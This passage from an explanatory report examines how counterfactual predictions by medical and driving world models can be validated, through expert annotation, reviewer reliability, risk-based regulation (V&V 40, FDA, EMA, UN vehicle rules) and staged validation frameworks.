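A second test does provide evidence about that step, for groups of patients. It used patients on low doses to estimate the results of high doses, then compared the estimates with the recorded results of patients on high doses. Annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the two groups were women and men, who received similar doses, there was little error for annotations to reduce. The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium,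 and averaging two models did not improve on the better model alone.

Those results are good, but the problem was favourable because potassium and sodium respond to a dose within hours and fairly predictably, unlike survival after sepsis. The team also had to estimate how often doctors would choose each dose, so it left out the correction from recorded outcomes and lost the protection described above.

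Whether another annotation is worth buying depends on who supplies it. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget among sources that differ in price, bias and random error. They use the annotations only in the model, as CANDOR recommends, so a biased source makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shift its average.

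Under their formula for a single treatment, whether more annotations help depends on how far off the annotator is on average. Suppose 200 similar patients include 40 who received the treatment, half of such patients survive on it, and annotations vary as much as real outcomes do. If the annotator is off by 20 percentage points on average, the first three annotations improve the estimate slightly, but having six is worse than having none. If the error is 10 points, the best number is about 13. At 5 points or less, every further annotation helps. When a source has little bias but a lot of random error, a few annotations can do harm even though a large batch helps.

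In a synthetic clinic with four invented sources, the best allocation reduced the mean squared error by 20.6% compared with no annotations. In a test built on students' homework records, with three language models as sources, the reduction was 10.8%. A simple rule that always chose the annotation with the largest immediate gain did nearly as well in both.

Choosing sources in this way requires knowing how biased each one is. The team estimated this from a pilot with 20 real outcomes and 20 annotations for each combination of treatment and type of person. A hospital could not run such a pilot for a treatment it never gives, so it would have to assume that the annotator is accurate. Xiang and colleagues leave human annotators to future work, so none of these four studies measured how accurately clinicians make the annotations the approach depends on.

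### How accurate the experts are

Other research has found expert judgement poor on related questions. In a 2021 study, *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists for the probability that each of five trials in their own field would succeed. Their average squared error was 0.29, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The specialists were about right on how many trials would succeed overall, but they could hardly tell which ones. Pooling their forecasts reduced the error to 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

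Trials could answer these questions because they were about averages. A trial can't show whether one particular patient would have lived with better care, but researchers can measure whether reviewers agree. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had fourteen trained doctors carry out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 is perfect.

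Disagreement on this scale can bias the result as well as make it less precise. Suppose that no death in a hospital was preventable, but each reviewer independently and wrongly calls 6% of deaths preventable. A study with one reviewer per death would report that 6% of the deaths were preventable. If two reviewers had to agree, the figure would be 0.4%. After allowing for the variation between reviewers and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived another three months in good mental condition with better care.

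Knowing how a case ended also changes how experts judge the decisions in it. *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) used two versions of each of 21 anaesthesia cases. The care was identical, but the patient's injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. The study had 112 anaesthetists rate the care, each seeing only one version of any case. They rated it appropriate less often when the injury was permanent, by 31 percentage points.

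Comparable evidence about crash investigators is much thinner. The two conventional reconstructions of Davis's eight pedestrian collisions gave different counts of how many the speed limit would have prevented, but this is only a hint, because it compares methods rather than people and covers very few cases. Although physics constrains investigators, the dispute over the Santa Monica collision shows that experts with the same facts can still disagree because they imagine different drivers.

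### A sounder way to run a review

The failures above suggest a procedure:

1. Give each reviewer one task at a time. A request to "assess the simulation" mixes up appearance, possibility and truth.
2. Hide whatever could steer the answer: which model produced the output, what the model recommends, and which cases are real. Tang and Wiens point out that annotators don't need to see the rule under evaluation, which makes them less likely to confirm what they already think of it.
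3. Have several reviewers answer independently, in writing, before they discuss anything.
4. Mix in cases with known answers and score the reviewers on them.
5. Ask for probabilities, and publish how they vary as well as their average. Four reviewers who answer 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% have the same average as four who all answer 50%, but the first four have revealed a disagreement that somebody should investigate.

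Blinding reviewers to the outcome needs care, because a counterfactual question uses the factual outcome. A patient's death within an hour of receiving a drug is evidence about how ill she was, and a reviewer who never learns of it can answer only the interventional question. The review should therefore have two stages. Reviewers first see what the doctor knew at the time and write down the chance of survival under each treatment. They then learn what happened and say how their answer for the other treatment changes. Researchers can compare the first answers with trial results for similar patients. The change shows how much weight reviewers give to the outcome, and whether they weigh good and bad outcomes equally.

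Cases with known answers are easy to find for plausibility ratings, because experts can rate real videos too. *REMEDY*, for instance, included a real video for each task to check that real demonstrations received reasonably high scores. If surgeons give generated operations 3.8, the generated ones look nearly real when real operations score 4.0, but much less so when real operations score 4.9.

Known answers about what would have happened are scarcer, but some exist. Patients in single-patient trials have taken both a drug and a placebo many times, so a reviewer can see part of the record and predict the rest. In driving, a simulator can run the same scene with a different action. If each of 20 such cases has two equally likely answers, a reviewer who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Twenty cases are therefore enough to catch a reviewer with no skill, but too few to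 distinguish a good reviewer from a very good one. Skill at predicting blood pressure may not carry over to predicting deaths from sepsis, so the known cases should resemble the real task as closely as possible.

Adding reviewers reduces only random errors. Ten doctors who learned from the same textbook may share its mistakes, and so may a language model trained on it. When APRIL's models received guidance from a reference work that hospital doctors also use, agreement between the models and those doctors would have been weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

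### When experts are all there is

Defenders of expert review can reply that for rare diseases, new operations and unusual crashes there are no trials, too few records and no trusted simulator. A doctor still has to treat the patient, and an experienced colleague's opinion is better than nothing.

This is true for the decision, but it doesn't make the opinion a good test of a model. Experts learn from cases, so they have had little practice or feedback on rare ones. A surgeon who has seen an operation twice knows what happened to two patients, but has never seen what would have happened to them without it. CANDOR cites limited experience with uncommon treatments as a reason to expect both systematic error and disagreement. If a model and an expert agree about a rare case, both may be extrapolating from more common cases.

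Expert opinions about rare cases are more useful for setting limits on an estimate than for supplying the estimate itself. Several specialists can independently estimate how many of the untreated patients would have survived on a drug, and an analyst can use the lowest and highest answers to narrow the worst-case bounds. Nobody can test those answers on the untreated patients, so the report on the model should give the range both with and without the specialists' answers. Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on the specialists rather than the records.

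## What regulators and researchers require before such predictions are used

Regulators ask whether the evidence for a learned model is good enough for one stated use, and rarely whether the model is correct in general. They require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. They take this approach because hospitals and car companies want to use these models long before anyone can settle every doubt about them.

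### Evidence in proportion to risk

The clearest version of this principle is V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. The letters stand for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with reality. A developer starts by writing down the decision at stake and the model's exact role in it, called the context of use. The developer then judges two things:

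- Model influence: how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- Decision consequence: how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Under the V&V 40 standard, the evidence has to be stronger when a decision relies more on the model or when a wrong decision could do more harm. The standard lists 13 factors, such as uncertainty in the inputs and how closely the test conditions resemble the intended use, but sets no pass mark. The developer has to justify how thoroughly they examined each factor.

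Suppose a model predicts how a potassium drip will change a patient's blood potassium. Too much potassium can stop the heart. The table shows how the principle applies to two uses of this model.

| | Suggesting a question to a doctor | Choosing the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Would a smaller dose be enough, given this patient's kidneys?" | A setting sent straight to the pump |
| Model influence | Low, because the doctor has the blood tests and picks the dose | High, because nobody reviews the setting |
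| Harm from a wrong answer | Usually a wasted minute, sometimes a worse dose | Possibly death |
| Reasonable evidence | Accurate forecasts at other hospitals, and predictions that rise with the dose | All of that, plus agreement with trials of different doses, tests in patients with failing kidneys, a hard limit on the dose and a trial of model-guided care |

A model that is dangerously wrong for one patient in 100 makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 patients. A doctor who catches 95% of them lets 5 through, while the pump delivers all 100. But if doctors get used to the model being right and start catching only half, 50 errors reach patients, although the software and its official purpose haven't changed. Fan and colleagues list such over-reliance among the main threats to the use of medical world models. A developer who claims that a model has low influence on decisions should therefore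 measure how often doctors overrule it, and whether they do so when it is wrong.

Risk-based rules also depend on developers being able to get more evidence with more effort. More effort can establish a drug's average effect, but even a very large ordinary trial usually can't determine the share of patients the drug harms. If a high-risk use depends on that share, more data of the same kind can't make it credible. The developer would have to change the use so that it depends on something testable, such as average survival under a dosing rule.

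### The American and European medicines regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted much of V&V 40 in its 2023 guidance on computer models in applications for medical devices. The guidance accepts several kinds of evidence, including comparisons of a simulated population with a real one, without matching individual patients. However, it covers models built on physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning, so it does not cover most of the models discussed so far.

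In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on learned models that support decisions about drugs. It centres on the same two judgements, the model's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong one. In one example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to identify the trial participants at low risk, who would go home after a dose instead of spending a day under observation. Both influence and consequence are high, because the model alone would decide who goes home and an error could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full a drug's vials are, but the factory also tests a sample of vials before release. This second check reduces the model's influence, so the model needs less supporting evidence.

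In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly issued ten principles for AI in drug development. The principles, listed in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, include a clear context of use and risk-based performance assessment. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) notes that the principles are voluntary, but the law firm expects them to shape later rules.

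Rules for medical devices that use generative AI are still at the stage of public consultation. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper that proposes to rate risk on two axes and to assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation, both before the device reaches patients. Benchmark tests work well when the right answers are known. Nobody knows how a particular patient would have fared on another drug, so benchmarks for such questions would have to use simulated cases or average effects from trials. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. Searches for these documents may need both terms because, according to FDA (2026), federal agencies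 now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".

Under a 2016 law, a program that advises doctors is not a medical device, and so does not need FDA review, if it meets certain conditions. The most important is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The potassium model might qualify when it suggests a question, but not when it controls a pump. This condition is harder to meet than it looks for counterfactual advice, because a doctor can review the blood tests behind a recommendation but cannot check whether the training data included every reason earlier doctors had for choosing a dose.

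The EMA's 2024 reflection paper separates risk to patients from impact on a regulatory decision, and it treats the use of AI to select patients or doses as high-risk on both counts. Companies that use AI this way should plan a fallback treatment in case the software fails. In a late-stage trial, the developer must test the model on newly collected data before using it, and the model may not keep learning during the trial. These are sensible protections against overfitting and undisclosed changes, but they don't protect against confounding, because a frozen model can repeat the same confounded prediction.

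### Simulated people with diabetes in place of animals

The best precedent for regulators trusting simulated patients is the UVA/Padova model of type 1 diabetes, from the universities of Virginia and Padova. People with this disease produce almost no insulin and have to inject it or wear a pump. In the 2000s, researchers were developing an artificial pancreas, in which software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump. A software error could make a patient's blood sugar dangerously low, so developers normally tested such software on animals before people.

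In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for those animal tests. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues described the accepted system in 2009. It had three parts:

- 300 simulated people (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), based on data from real individuals and chosen to cover the range of metabolism seen in type 1 diabetes.
- A simulation of the errors that glucose sensors on the market made.
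- A simulation of how real pumps deliver insulin in small separate doses.

The model's equations describe how the gut absorbs a meal, how insulin moves through the body and how the liver and muscles respond. Researchers had estimated many of the quantities in these equations from an experiment on 204 people without diabetes, using chemical tracers to track glucose from a meal separately from glucose released by the liver. They then adjusted the model for type 1 diabetes and checked that it reproduced real patients' blood sugar swings after meals. Within months, the FDA allowed a human trial of dosing software whose preclinical evidence came from simulation.

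Several things made this case easier than most. Blood sugar responds to insulin within hours, and researchers can give the same person different doses on different days. The simulated people only had to vary enough to expose dangerous software, so none had to match a particular patient. The simulator replaced tests on animals, which are an imperfect guide to human metabolism. Human trials still followed, so the doctors supervising them had another chance to catch any problem the simulator missed.

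Even so, the accepted version of the UVA/Padova simulator was incomplete. A 2013 update improved the simulation of low blood sugar and added glucagon, a hormone that raises it. Later work added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Software that looked safe at breakfast when tested on the first version might therefore have failed overnight in a real patient. Fan and colleagues conclude that learned simulators will need comparable evidence for each purpose. UVA/Padova's acceptance is not evidence that a model can choose between two cancer drugs.

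### Predicted control outcomes in randomized trials

Regulators have also accepted a use of learned models in which a bad prediction does little damage. In 2022 the EMA issued a favourable opinion on PROCOVA, a method from the company Unlearn for trials with outcomes measured on a scale. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on control patients from earlier trials.
2. Before treatment starts, use the model to predict how each participant in the new trial would fare in the control group. Unlearn calls these predictions digital twins.
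3. Randomize the participants as usual, then adjust the comparison between the arms for the predictions.

The adjustment removes variation in outcomes that was predictable at the start of the trial. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the outcomes, the variance of the estimated effect falls to 1 − ρ² times its unadjusted value. With ρ = 0.5, a trial of 750 people is about as precise as an unadjusted trial of 1,000. The gain in precision is smaller if the trial would have adjusted for age or severity anyway.

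Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, from an average of 150 in the control arm to 142 in the treated arm. The model wrongly predicts an average of 145 without the drug in both arms. Since both predictions are 5 points too low, the error cancels when the arms are compared, and the estimated effect is still 8. If the company had dropped the control arm and compared treated patients with their predictions, it would have estimated an effect of 3 points (145 − 142). If the model had predicted 155, the estimate would have been 13.

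Randomization therefore protects the trial from the model's mistakes. If the model predicts poorly, the trial needs as many participants as it would without it, but an ineffective drug won't look effective as a result. The EMA's opinion supports this use, but not replacing control groups with simulated ones. It also doesn't certify the prediction for any individual participant, because the method works as long as the predictions are helpful on average.

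### Rules for automated vehicles

European regulators approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and they accept simulation as part of the evidence. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires developers to show their simulation tools are credible. Developers must document the tools' limits, the origin of the data and the staff's experience, and compare simulated results with physical tests. As in V&V 40, the scrutiny depends on how severe the consequences of an error would be and how much the case for safety relies on the simulation.

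Comparing a simulation with physical tests provides good evidence about how well it models braking and steering. If a car stops in 22 m on a test track and in 22.3 m in the simulation, the close match supports the simulation's model of braking. Track tests provide much less evidence about whether the driver behind would have braked in time, because people on a test track know they are in a test.

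The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, specifies what a competent human driver would have achieved. In one of its driver models, a person takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) slower and the brakes reach full force at once, the gap shrinks by 6.4 m before the driver brakes and by another 2.0 m before the speeds become equal. The driver can therefore avoid a collision if the other car cuts in more than 8.4 m ahead. Adding 0.2 seconds to the reaction time raises this distance by 1.1 m, so which collisions count as avoidable depends on the reaction time regulators assume. Olleja and colleagues found this driver model, among others, unrealistic.

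The UN's vehicle forum has also been preparing a broader regulation for all automated driving systems. Its working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote planned for June. The draft requires a written safety case, audits, track and road tests, monitoring after sale, and evidence that any simulation is credible.

The United States has no comparable federal approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and no federal standard specifies how accurate a simulation of automated driving must be. The road safety regulator can demand evidence after something goes wrong, as when it asked Waymo for its simulations of the Santa Monica collision. States such as California also require their own permits.

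None of these rules sets a test for a counterfactual claim about a recorded crash. The European and UN rules concern how a system behaves in specified kinds of situations, which is an interventional question. A company can publicly claim that a human driver would have hit a child at 14 mph without showing a regulator the reaction time it assumed for that driver.

### Laudy's five levels of validation

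Researchers have proposed more specific requirements. Laudy groups tests of a digital twin into five cumulative levels and says which claims each level can support.

| Level | Test | What passing supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compare the simulated and real distributions of outcomes under each treatment | The average effect, though errors in different groups may cancel |
| 1 | Make the same comparison among patients with similar characteristics | Average effects in those groups |
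| 2 | Compare each person's predicted and recorded outcomes | Accuracy under the treatment the person received |
| 3 | Compare predicted effects with a trial or a natural experiment | The step from the treatment received to the alternative |
| 4 | Change the assumed link between a person's two outcomes, and run placebo and dose tests | An account of how far claims about individuals depend on that assumption |

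Level 0 is not enough because a twin can predict the average correctly and still be wrong about each group of patients. Suppose it predicts 90% survival for younger patients and 50% for older ones, while the true rates are 80% and 60%. If the two groups are the same size, the predicted average of 70% is exactly right. Level 1 can detect this error. Both levels are most informative with trial data.

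Level 3 is the most valuable for choosing treatments and the hardest to reach for new ones. A developer can compare a twin's predictions with the results of a trial of an established drug, but must then argue that the twin will be equally accurate for a drug nobody has tested. If a good trial of the new drug already exists, it has measured the average effect, and the twin is needed only for groups that the trial was too small to study.

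At level 4, Laudy recommends the copula sensitivity index. To calculate it, the developer reruns the twin with separate random numbers for the two treatments, which removes the assumed link between a person's two outcomes. The index is the largest gap, from 0 to 1, between the cumulative distributions of individual effects in the original run and the rerun. It can easily mislead. In Laudy's example of two simulators with the same average effect, the one with a correlation of 0.9 between a person's outcomes scores 0.25, and the one with a correlation of −0.5 scores 0.05. The second simulator's low score means only that its assumption was already close to independence, not that it is more robust. A simulator that used separate random numbers from the start would score zero.

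The range of answers under every possible link therefore matters more than the index. Laudy recommends calculating that range first and calling a result robust only if the whole range supports the same conclusion. According to Laudy, no simulator built on a language model has yet completed the full set of tests for a specific causal question.

### What a model can do and what the evidence supports

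Qazi and colleagues define four capability levels for medical world models, based on what a model does. Fan and colleagues later set the minimum evidence for each level. These requirements are cumulative, and Fan and colleagues consider them necessary but not sufficient for clinical use.

| Capability | Typical claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L1: forecasting | "This is how the illness will develop under usual care" | Tests on later patients and at other sites, with calibrated uncertainty |
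| L2: forecasting under a chosen action | "This is what will happen on this drug" | Tests that the forecast responds to the action in the known direction |
| L3: comparing actions | "This drug would be better for this patient than that one" | A precisely defined effect, checks for overlap, sensitivity analyses and comparison with randomized trials |
| L4: planning | "Following this plan improves outcomes safely" | A safety case, staged prospective trials and monitoring after deployment |

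A model can therefore have an advanced capability with very little evidence to support it. Software that ranks ten treatments performs an L3 task even if nobody has tested its rankings. Most of the systems Qazi and colleagues reviewed in 2025 were at L1 or L2.

To move from L2 to L3, Qazi and colleagues call for data from several sites, matched groups of patients or natural experiments, and review by clinicians. A natural experiment can contradict a predicted treatment effect, but data from other hospitals can't expose a bias that all hospitals share, and clinicians usually can't tell which of two plausible outcomes a patient would have had. A developer with only multi-site data and clinician review would still have little support for an L3 claim.

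Evidence for a higher-level system can also be easier to obtain than evidence for a lower-level one. Fan and colleagues describe an L4 system that guides an operator towards a standard ultrasound view of the carotid artery in the neck. It reached the view in 86% of trials on recorded data and in 83% of attempts on new volunteers. Testing the plan directly is quick and easy because the operator sees the result of moving the probe within seconds and can try again. An L3 comparison of two cancer treatments may take years to test, and a patient who has had one treatment can't go back and try the other instead.

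### How present practice compares

More than half of the 14 studies that met the strict definition in Fan and colleagues' review were preprints when the search ended on 20 July 2026. The review doesn't give the number of these studies with external or prospective validation, but it describes the strongest evidence for ten representative systems. One of them, Brain-WM, which predicts MRI scans of brain tumours, had been tested on outside groups of patients. Another, MeWM, had 78 outside cases, but its developers used most of them to adapt and validate the model, leaving few for an independent test. The review lists no prospective evidence of better patient outcomes for any of the ten.

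The evidence for CaMeWM, the liver cancer model described earlier, is uneven. Its overlap check and doubly robust evaluation belong at L3, but it doesn't yet meet the requirement for L1 because it hasn't been tested at another hospital.

Some developers still test counterfactual simulations only by checking whether the results look medically sensible. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of more than 300,000 patients at a Tokyo hospital. For 195 COVID-19 admissions from 2023, they changed the patient's age or one of two blood results, CRP (a sign of inflammation) or creatinine (which rises when the kidneys fail), and generated 256 possible versions of the following week for each change.

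The team had listed nine expected effects in advance, such as more deaths among older patients. Deaths rose with all three simulated changes, and use of the antiviral remdesivir fell as kidney function got worse, in line with medical advice at the time. Contrary to two of the expectations, greater age did not consistently increase remdesivir use or the number of long stays. The expected link between worse kidney function and longer stays appeared only as a trend that chance could explain.

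These results show that the model learned real patterns in hospital care, but they are weak evidence that it can predict counterfactual outcomes, because an ordinary forecast would show the same patterns. For example, patients with high CRP die more often whether or not CRP is harmful itself. The experiment also never changed a treatment, so it can't show whether remdesivir would have saved anyone. Akagi and colleagues compared directions because, as they acknowledge, true counterfactual outcomes can't be observed.

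Checking whether a forecast moves in the right direction is more useful when the tester changes a treatment whose effect is known. Fan and colleagues report a study that did this on several datasets, five of which had a known correct direction. On four of those five, the models with the most accurate forecasts did no better than chance at moving the forecast the right way. Training the models on the known directions improved this without changing their accuracy. A hospital that chose among such models by forecast accuracy alone could easily pick one that predicts the opposite of a drug's real effect. Realistic output is no better a guide, because a generator can produce convincing samples without having learned how actions change what happens next (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Medical world models*).

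Other weaknesses in testing can make even the forecasts look more accurate than they are. In one study that Fan and colleagues cite, a forecasting model's error was roughly 60% higher when it was tested on new patients than when it was tested on new stretches of data from patients in its training data.

### Too weak or too strict

People who want stricter rules can point to the record of simpler software. Fan and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning system that many American hospitals had already adopted. The system raised alerts for 18% of hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Most AI devices that the FDA had cleared had been tested only on past data when their makers applied. Randomized trials were also rare. A 2022 review found 41 trials of machine learning in health care, none of which followed the relevant reporting guidelines in full. The sepsis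 system performed this badly even though doctors can later confirm who had the disease. That is a reason to demand more evidence for counterfactual predictions, which nobody can confirm.

Others worry more about delay. When it announced its August paper, the FDA described using AI to bring innovative medical products to market faster as a government priority, and its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said the United States must lead in the technology's safe development and use. A trial of model-guided care can need thousands of patients in each arm. Small developers can't afford trials that large, and rare diseases don't have enough patients for them. If regulators had insisted on animal tests for every version of the artificial pancreas, patients would probably have waited longer for it, with little gain in safety.

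Researchers also disagree about how much testing is needed. Qazi and colleagues suggest small prospective pilots before a planning system goes into use. Fan and colleagues want comparisons with usual care at several hospitals before anyone treats simulations as recommendations. A pilot can show whether doctors understand the output and whether the software fails in obvious ways, but it can't establish safety. If 50 patients go through a pilot without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 6%.

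The kind of evidence required matters at least as much as the amount, though most of this disagreement is about the amount. A rule that made developers test forecasts at ten hospitals would be expensive to follow, and a model that gets the direction of a drug's effect wrong would still pass. Checking the direction of known effects costs far less and would catch that error. For the potassium model, passing this check and having a good forecasting record might be enough to let it suggest questions. It would be hard to avoid paying for a proper trial before letting it set the pump.
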